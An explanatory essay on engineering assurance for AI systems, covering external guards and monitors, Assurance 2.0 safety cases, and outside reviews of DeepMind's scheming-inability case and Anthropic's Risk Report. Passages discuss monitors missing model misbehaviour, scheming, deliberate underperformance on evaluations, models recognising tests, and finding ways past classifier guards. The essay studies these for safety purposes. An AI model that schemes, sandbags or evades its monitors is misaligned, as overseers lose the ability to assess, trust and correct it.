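A guard needs information about its surroundings, and often only AI can provide it. A conventional program can check whether a car's planned turn would hit a pedestrian, but it relies on machine learning to detect the pedestrian.

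Extra sensors don't necessarily solve this. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept switching between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and never correctly predicted her path. Bloomfield and Rushby note that engineers now have better methods for combining sensors, but still no way to assure those methods.

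Language models are harder to guard than reactors. A reactor has a safe temperature range, but no instrument can measure whether medical advice is sound, so the guard has to understand the advice. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that checking such systems will probably involve more AI. Sometimes a simple test helps. For example, a bank can run the same loan application twice, changing only the applicant's race or gender, and compare the decisions. For most other tasks, they recommend an external guard built on a different model, because a guardrail inside the first model shares its mistaken picture of the situation. Even then, they promise only weak assurance. The Mythos 5 incident illustrates this weakness, since the monitors that missed it relied on the model's own account of where it was.

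Adelard describes three kinds of monitor. One checks that the inputs and surroundings are those the AI was built for, another looks for signs of trouble in the AI's internal state, and the third checks that its outputs stay within safe bounds. Some AI behaviour may be so complex that only another AI system, perhaps a simpler one, can monitor it. When a highly autonomous system plans a long series of actions, a monitor may be unable to judge the plan and able to react only once something has become unsafe. A human supervisor can take over only if they notice the problem in time.

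Adelard therefore expects fully autonomous AI in the nuclear industry to be limited mostly to work that doesn't affect safety, or to places where physical barriers contain it, as with a robot in an enclosed space. Such a boundary is much harder to draw around the AI agents Bloomfield and Rushby describe, which may do almost any job a person does at a computer.

### Have the safety frameworks caught up?

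In 2024 Bloomfield and Rushby complained that none of the corporate or national frameworks they had examined mentioned guards, diversity or defence in depth. The frameworks relied on weak methods such as red-teaming to find problems, and on adjusting the model to fix them. Bloomfield and Rushby compared this approach to a fox guarding the henhouse.

The complaint is now out of date for at least one developer. Anthropic uses "classifier guards", models that sort material into categories such as dangerous and harmless, to protect against chemical and biological weapons. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* includes a goal, set in February 2026, to develop an internal method that finds ways past these guards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. The company reported in October that it had succeeded with an automated system.

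Bloomfield and Rushby would probably welcome the guards but consider them insufficient. The classifiers are themselves learned models, and this goal covers deliberate misuse, not the ordinary mistakes that worry Bloomfield and Rushby most. The goal also included better red-teaming, which can reveal weaknesses but cannot show that the failure rate is very low.

### Can anyone understand the model itself?

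The case for guards depends on the claim that nobody understands learned models well enough to verify them directly. Interpretability researchers are trying to work out how the activity inside a neural network produces its outputs. If they succeeded completely, engineers could regain the kind of knowledge that justifies 95% prior confidence in an aircraft system.

So far, the evidence favours Bloomfield and Rushby. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team has shifted from its long-term aim of fully understanding models, which has proved difficult, to work that can help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already given up "ambitious reverse-engineering" for more practical goals (Smith, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). Neither change proves that full understanding is impossible, and Lindsey also attributes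 Anthropic's shift to the urgent need to investigate and catch misbehaviour in current models.

Partial understanding is already useful, however. Lindsey describes tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic uses monitors based on them in production. They are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. But they may become more important, because monitors that read only a model's outputs and written reasoning may start to miss more. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Bloomfield and Rushby treat the model as a black box and put the protection outside it, but that protection may increasingly need access to the model's internal activity.

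### Proof as an alternative

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a more ambitious remedy called "Guaranteed Safe AI". In this approach, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification, assuming that the world model is right. Proponents consider the approach promising and underexplored. Koopman's example shows its appeal, because a proof covers every case in the world model, however rare. When Bloomfield and Rushby wrote their paper, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) had a related programme called Safeguarded AI.

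Bloomfield and Rushby exempt the proposal from their complaint about frameworks, but object that it covers only three of the eight steps of safety engineering: describing the environment, setting safety requirements and performing verification. It leaves out hazard analysis, requirements validation and the overall assurance case, though they say the missing steps may be implicit. The omission matters because even a perfect proof that the 737 MAX's software met its specification would not have revealed the danger of relying on a single sensor.

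This is a good reason to add the missing steps, but not to give up on proof. Guards have the same weakness, since somebody must first choose the right boundary for them to enforce. Bloomfield and Rushby rate a proof with well-examined assumptions above statistical testing. Their stronger objection is practical. In the companion report, they call such proposals speculative because they think the necessary understanding of AI is currently out of reach.

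### What they ask of developers

Bloomfield and Rushby ask developers to build systems with defence in depth, diversity, external checks and partitioning, which separates critical parts from the rest so that faults cannot easily spread. Because a company that builds on somebody else's model needs the developer's help to do this, they also ask for programming interfaces and "hooks", points where the company can attach its own checks. Before a patient sees a draft answer, for example, a hospital could use these to send it to a human reviewer, a different model or a program that applies fixed rules. Bloomfield and Rushby also want developers to give these companies access to the evidence behind the developers' safety claims. If Lindsey is right about written reasoning, the interfaces may need to expose some of the model's internal activity too.

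Bloomfield and Rushby call improvements inside the model welcome and necessary. That position is sounder than their slogan, which is to "stop trying to align AI models" and start engineering systems that use AI safely. If a model makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 requests and the guard misses one in 1,000 of those errors, harm gets through about once in a million requests, and halving either rate halves the harm.

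Bloomfield and Rushby also call for research on AI-based checkers that are "demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor". Testing can demonstrate this for everyday errors. But if the checker is itself a neural network, showing that it is reliable against the rarest and most serious failures would take too many tests, just as it would for the model it checks. They therefore prefer designs in which the last layer of protection is a conventional guard that engineers fully understand.

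## What makes an argument for safety worth trusting?

Bloomfield and Rushby think the main dangers in assurance are complacency and confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The engineers who build a guard often also write the argument that it works, and they want to see it used. Barrett, Fox and colleagues point out in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) that a developer who hopes to show that a model cannot help with cyberattacks may test it on tasks that are unlikely to bring out the ability. The developer's conclusion could then be wrong even if every test result is genuine.

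Bloomfield and Rushby find that people who apply assurance cases to AI are often not sceptical enough. To remedy this, they recommend Assurance 2.0, a stricter method for building and challenging these cases.

### A small case, step by step

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to draft answers to patients' questions about medicines. A conventional program acts as a guard and blocks any draft with a dose above the maximum in a table. The hospital wants to claim that patients are adequately protected from overdoses in these answers. (The example and its figures are invented.)

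An Assurance 2.0 case consists of claims, evidence such as tests and reviews, and an argument that connects them. The argument uses only five kinds of step, which Bloomfield and Rushby call building blocks:

1. Concretion makes a vague claim precise. "Adequately protected" becomes "at most one answer in 100,000 reaches a patient with an overdose in it".
2. Calculation derives one figure from others. If the model drafts an overdose at most once in 1,000 answers, and the guard misses at most one in 100 of those, then at most one answer in 100,000 gets through.
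3. Decomposition splits a claim into parts. The claim about the guard becomes one claim about adults' doses and another about children's.
4. Substitution replaces a claim with one that is easier to check. "The guard misses at most one in 100 of the children's overdoses that the model drafts in use" now rests on "the guard blocked all 300 children's overdoses in a test".
5. Evidence incorporation connects that last claim to the test report.

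Each step should be deductive as far as possible, meaning that the upper claim must be true if the lower ones are. This usually requires a side-claim that states the condition for the step to work. When a claim about all patients is split into claims about two groups, for example, the side-claim is that the two groups cover every patient.

The substitution is the hardest step to justify because it goes from a measured claim about what happened in the test to a useful claim about what will happen in the hospital. If the 300 overdoses were a random sample of those the model drafts in use, catching all of them would give 95% confidence that the guard misses fewer than one in 100. If the testers made up the overdoses, the side-claim is doubtful. Even with a perfect sample, the step is not fully deductive, so Bloomfield and Rushby would flag it and examine the evidence with special care.

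In Assurance 2.0, a "theory" can justify such a step. A theory is a self-contained, reusable argument for a method, such as statistical testing, and includes the conditions under which the method works. Bloomfield and Rushby complain that AI evaluation lacks theories that lead "from something measured to something useful".

### Putting doubts on the record

Anyone who reviews the case can attach a defeater, a recorded doubt, to any part of it. A pharmacist might object that the guard reads doses only in milligrams and would let "four teaspoons" through. The engineers can refute this by showing that the guard blocks any dose it cannot read. Otherwise they have to change the guard or the argument. Until they resolve the doubt, the challenged claim counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that rests on it, including the top one. Refuted defeaters stay in the file so a later reviewer with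 the same worry can find the answer.

A counter-case is a whole argument for the opposite conclusion. A patients' group might argue that the adviser is unsafe for people who take several medicines, because the table lists maximum doses only for drugs taken alone. Bloomfield and Rushby also see counter-cases as a way to set out disagreements about values, such as those in the debate over existential risk, where technically sound arguments can start from different judgments.

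The challenge ends when the case is indefeasible, meaning no credible new information would change the judgment. A finished case may contain residual risks, but only if somebody has assessed them as negligible and accepted them.

### How much does a piece of evidence add?

A reviewer may believe a claim strongly after seeing the evidence only because they believed it strongly before. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore propose measures of how much the evidence itself contributes. For a claim C and evidence E, the paper gives two:

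- Keynes's measure is log [P(C given E) / P(C)]. It compares belief in the claim after and before the evidence.
- Good's measure is log [P(E given C) / P(E given not C)]. It compares how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false.

Take the claim that the guard misses at most one in 100 children's overdoses. Suppose a realistic test has a 90% chance of a clean result if the claim is true and a 10% chance if it is false. An easy test has a 99% chance of a clean result if the claim is true and a 90% chance if it is false. With logarithms to base 10, a clean result has these effects:

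| Test | Belief before | Belief after | Keynes | Good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 50% | 90% | 0.26 | 0.95 |
| Easy | 90% | 91% | 0.004 | 0.04 |
| Realistic | 90% | 99% | 0.04 | 0.95 |

The first two reviewers end up with almost the same belief, but the easy test contributes almost nothing to it. The last row shows why both measures are useful. Keynes's measure falls when the reviewer is already nearly convinced, while Good's depends only on how well the test separates a good guard from a bad one.

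The weakness is that someone has to supply the probabilities. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, tried the approach on a published AI safety case. The two team members who did this thought it made them examine the evidence properly, but did not find the outputs directly useful. The team reported verbal grades such as "weak confirmation" because the probabilities were highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. The measures are probably most useful for prompting assessors to ask whether the same result would have appeared if the claim were false.

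### Adding up the confidence

Small doubts accumulate quickly, as Barrett and colleagues showed in 2025 with a fragment of a safety case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. The fragment's main claim is that a developer can detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. This rests on three claims: that detecting the attack takes one day, revising the safety case takes five, and switching the model off takes one. The argument therefore depends on seven parts: evidence for each of the three claims, a side-claim for each that its evidence is relevant, and a side-claim that the stages follow each other without delay.

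All seven parts have to hold. If they are independent and each has probability p of holding, the overall confidence is p⁷. For that to reach 95%, p must be about 99.3%. With 95% confidence in each part, the overall confidence would be only about 70%.

A more cautious method adds up the doubts. An overall doubt of 5%, shared equally among seven claims, allows each about 0.7%, so each again needs about 99.3% confidence. This method does not need the claims to be independent, although Barrett and colleagues write that both methods assume it. The chance that at least one claim is false can never exceed the sum of their separate chances of being false. Dependence can make the overall doubt lower than that sum. If the seven claims were either all true or all false, 95% confidence in each would give 95% confidence overall.

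Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify 99.3% confidence in a claim about, say, how fast executives would switch off a profitable model. A full case also has many more than seven parts. Because each step adds some doubt, a thorough case can score worse than a careless one. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the absolute figures mean little and recommend them mainly for comparing versions of an argument. This leaves a gap in their approach, because if combining the figures in a case cannot supply the prior confidence that lets aircraft makers shorten their testing, that confidence has to come from expert judgment.

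### What deciders and users need

How strong a case must be depends on the decision as well as the system. Bloomfield and Rushby call this decision criticality, and ask how much harm a bad decision could do before anyone noticed and whether anyone could undo it. The hospital might first try its adviser on a few patients while a nurse reads every answer, and stop the next morning if something went wrong. But nobody could reverse a decision to publish the same underlying model for anyone to download.

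Bloomfield and Rushby's third warning is that AI assurance may fail to communicate its claims, partly because an assurance case is often far too long for the people who rely on it. They want users to have access to the case and to a sentencing statement, in which the evaluators briefly explain why the system is safe, how far to trust it and under what conditions. In the hospital's statement, the evaluators might write that staff must switch the adviser off whenever the guard isn't working. Bloomfield and Rushby report no trial of whether users understand such statements, and they say less about how to reach the general public.

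Bloomfield and Rushby want standards bodies to deliver theories instead of guidelines, ideally theories that have already been approved. They find arguments about how a system behaves more compelling than arguments that it complies with rules, although a very dangerous system needs both, plus an analysis of its vulnerabilities. The companion report similarly favors goal-based regulation over codes of practice. Goal-based regulation sets an outcome and leaves the developer to justify the means.

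### What outside reviewers found

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that such harm requires both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, a model's grasp of what it is and its circumstances. Tests suggested that the model lacked these abilities.

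The 2026 review by Barrett and colleagues used Assurance 2.0. Bloomfield was a co-author, credited with work on the methodology and the writing. A team of six spent about four person-months on the review. They found DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so they chose their own threshold of $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths or thousands of casualties. It was also unclear whether "internal deployment" meant deployment to a few research teams or to all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

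The reviewers also disputed the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The 2024 CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone, though no one was hiding anything. In 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Knight's loss falls below the reviewers' threshold, but CrowdStrike refutes the premise as DeepMind worded it. DeepMind could limit the premise to deliberate harm, but it would then have to explain why a saboteur would do less damage than a careless employee with the same access.

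The test results were stronger evidence that the model did poorly on these particular tasks than that it lacked the abilities in real use. The reviewers also saw no proof that the model had not deliberately underperformed. They wrote three counter-cases, criticising the reliance on evaluations, the reliance on human oversight, and the lack of assurance about DeepMind's organisation and processes.

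The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or meant it as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard. DeepMind answered questions about the top-level claim and had a chance to comment on a draft. The review shows that outsiders can find serious gaps in a few months, but not that Assurance 2.0 finds more of them than another method would, since it had no comparison group and one of the method's inventors took part.

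Anthropic has gone further in showing outsiders its reasoning. Its *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, argues through eight numbered claims that misalignment poses little risk of catastrophe. One claim, that the company has considered enough threats, resembles what Assurance 2.0 calls a side-claim. One of the listed limitations, that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, resembles what it calls a defeater.

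Jurkovic and colleagues, the METR reviewers who thought the risk was probably low, still called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The terms of a review matter too. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of their review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Anthropic supplied extensive non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, and METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions.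 METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

An earlier exchange shows the value of challenging a safety argument. In May, METR (2026) published a review finding that the same section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR also published an updated review alongside it, which covered the changes it expected Anthropic to make. The DeepMind reviewers had no such exchange.

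### Can language models help?

Four person-months is a long time when new models appear every few months. Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to update their cases frequently and to automate more of the work. They have helped develop tools that assemble much of a case from a library of theories, but the claims must be written in a formal language that a computer can process.

In *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, a talk from March 2025, Bloomfield (2025) reported using Google's Gemini Pro to translate 285 claims from real safety cases into formal subject-verb-object statements and back into English. When he compared the results with the originals, about 35% matched directly and 52% kept their meaning, but 36 claims, or 13%, had their meaning altered or lost. In one, "socio-technical-financial-political complexities" became "complexities". Translating back can also miss mistakes.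 If the model turned "the assessment was performed" into "the assessment was adequate", the English version would repeat the error.

Bloomfield also asked ChatGPT and Gemini Pro to find defeaters in an engineering project's report. Each raised some doubts the other missed, which supports using more than one model. Neither found the defeater he considered most important, although they found its general class. These were small trials of models that are now old, so the error rates are weak evidence about current ones.

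Bloomfield's other worry applies however good the models are. He thinks people learn how a system can fail partly by struggling to write its case, and that long, persuasive lists of doubts written by a model can replace this thinking. If a model produces a flawless case that nobody at the hospital has thought through, the staff may still not know what to do when the guard fails.

### The case against safety cases

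*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) urged developers to start writing and sharing safety cases and to commit to using them in deployment decisions. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that the resulting work uses safety engineering's term but not enough of its practice. In their view, developers write most cases for frontier AI at the end of development and argue that a model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and its tests are only one part of the argument. They note that people justify safety cases for AI by their success in other industries, but this justification fails if the methods behind that success are missing.

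This largely agrees with Bloomfield and Rushby, whose eight steps begin long before there is anything to test. It implies that a developer's safety case should also cover choices such as what to leave out of the training data.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has a more basic objection. He thinks writing a safety case would harm researchers' reasoning because they would have to argue that a model is safe. A company that was going to release the model anyway would also press them to make the case look good. He would rather have companies collect the evidence for and against risk in a report. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case does collect evidence about risk throughout development. They think his criticism applies to "paper safety", the rubber-stamping that safety engineers themselves have long criticised.

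The reply explains what a good case should be, but Greenblatt's worry is about what a company under commercial pressure will write. Defeaters and counter-cases help only if the people who raise them do not depend on the product's release. But a safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer. It fails if the evidence is thin, whereas readers of a risk report may take a lack of evidence for danger as permission to go ahead. The two formats also overlap. Anthropic's document is a risk report, but it makes numbered claims and lists doubts, and METR could challenge it much as it would challenge a safety case.

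### Can an opaque model meet the standard?

Indefeasibility is hardest to achieve for claims about what a model will never do. Somebody may find a new way around its training, or a better test may reveal an ability that earlier tests missed. Such discoveries remain credible possibilities as long as nobody understands how the model works. The DeepMind reviewers add that developers are deliberately improving some of the abilities that the safety case requires the model to lack, such as situational awareness. A case that rests only on an opaque model's good behaviour therefore cannot be indefeasible today by Bloomfield and Rushby's definition.

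Claims about what surrounds the model can be easier to trust than claims about the model itself. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a civil nuclear reactor, which cannot explode like a bomb because its core does not contain enough fissile material. That argument is much stronger than a calculation that an explosion is very unlikely. Similarly, the hospital's adviser cannot change a prescription if it has no connection to the pharmacy's computers. Somebody still has to check that the connection is absent, as Anthropic's cybersecurity tests showed. Cutting the connection also does not prevent bad advice, which is the main hazard of an adviser.

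Monitoring after release has a circular problem, which Barrett and colleagues encountered in their cyber example. Developers cannot test in advance for a completely new kind of attack, so the safety case relies on detecting one later. But the monitoring might miss it, and somebody must assess that residual risk before accepting it. Nobody can convincingly assess the risk of an attack that hasn't been imagined. Barrett and colleagues suggest relying more on resilience, which may be reasonable when society can recover from the harm. If it cannot, the developer has to restrict the system until the argument holds, or accept that the case has failed.

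### What they ask for

Bloomfield and Rushby ask developers to build rigorous, sceptical assurance cases into their safety frameworks, use counter-cases, and look for evidence against their own claims. They want every deployment decision to take account of how quickly people could detect and reverse a mistake. They see the main task for evaluators, including the safety institutes, as developing theories that connect test results to behaviour in use with a known level of confidence. They ask governments, universities, companies and civil society to support the kind of open and varied discussion through which critical systems engineering matured.

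Bloomfield and Rushby do not say who should be able to stop a deployment when an assurance case fails. In aviation, a regulator can ground an aeroplane. If no one has comparable power over AI, a developer could publish a highly critical review and release the model anyway.
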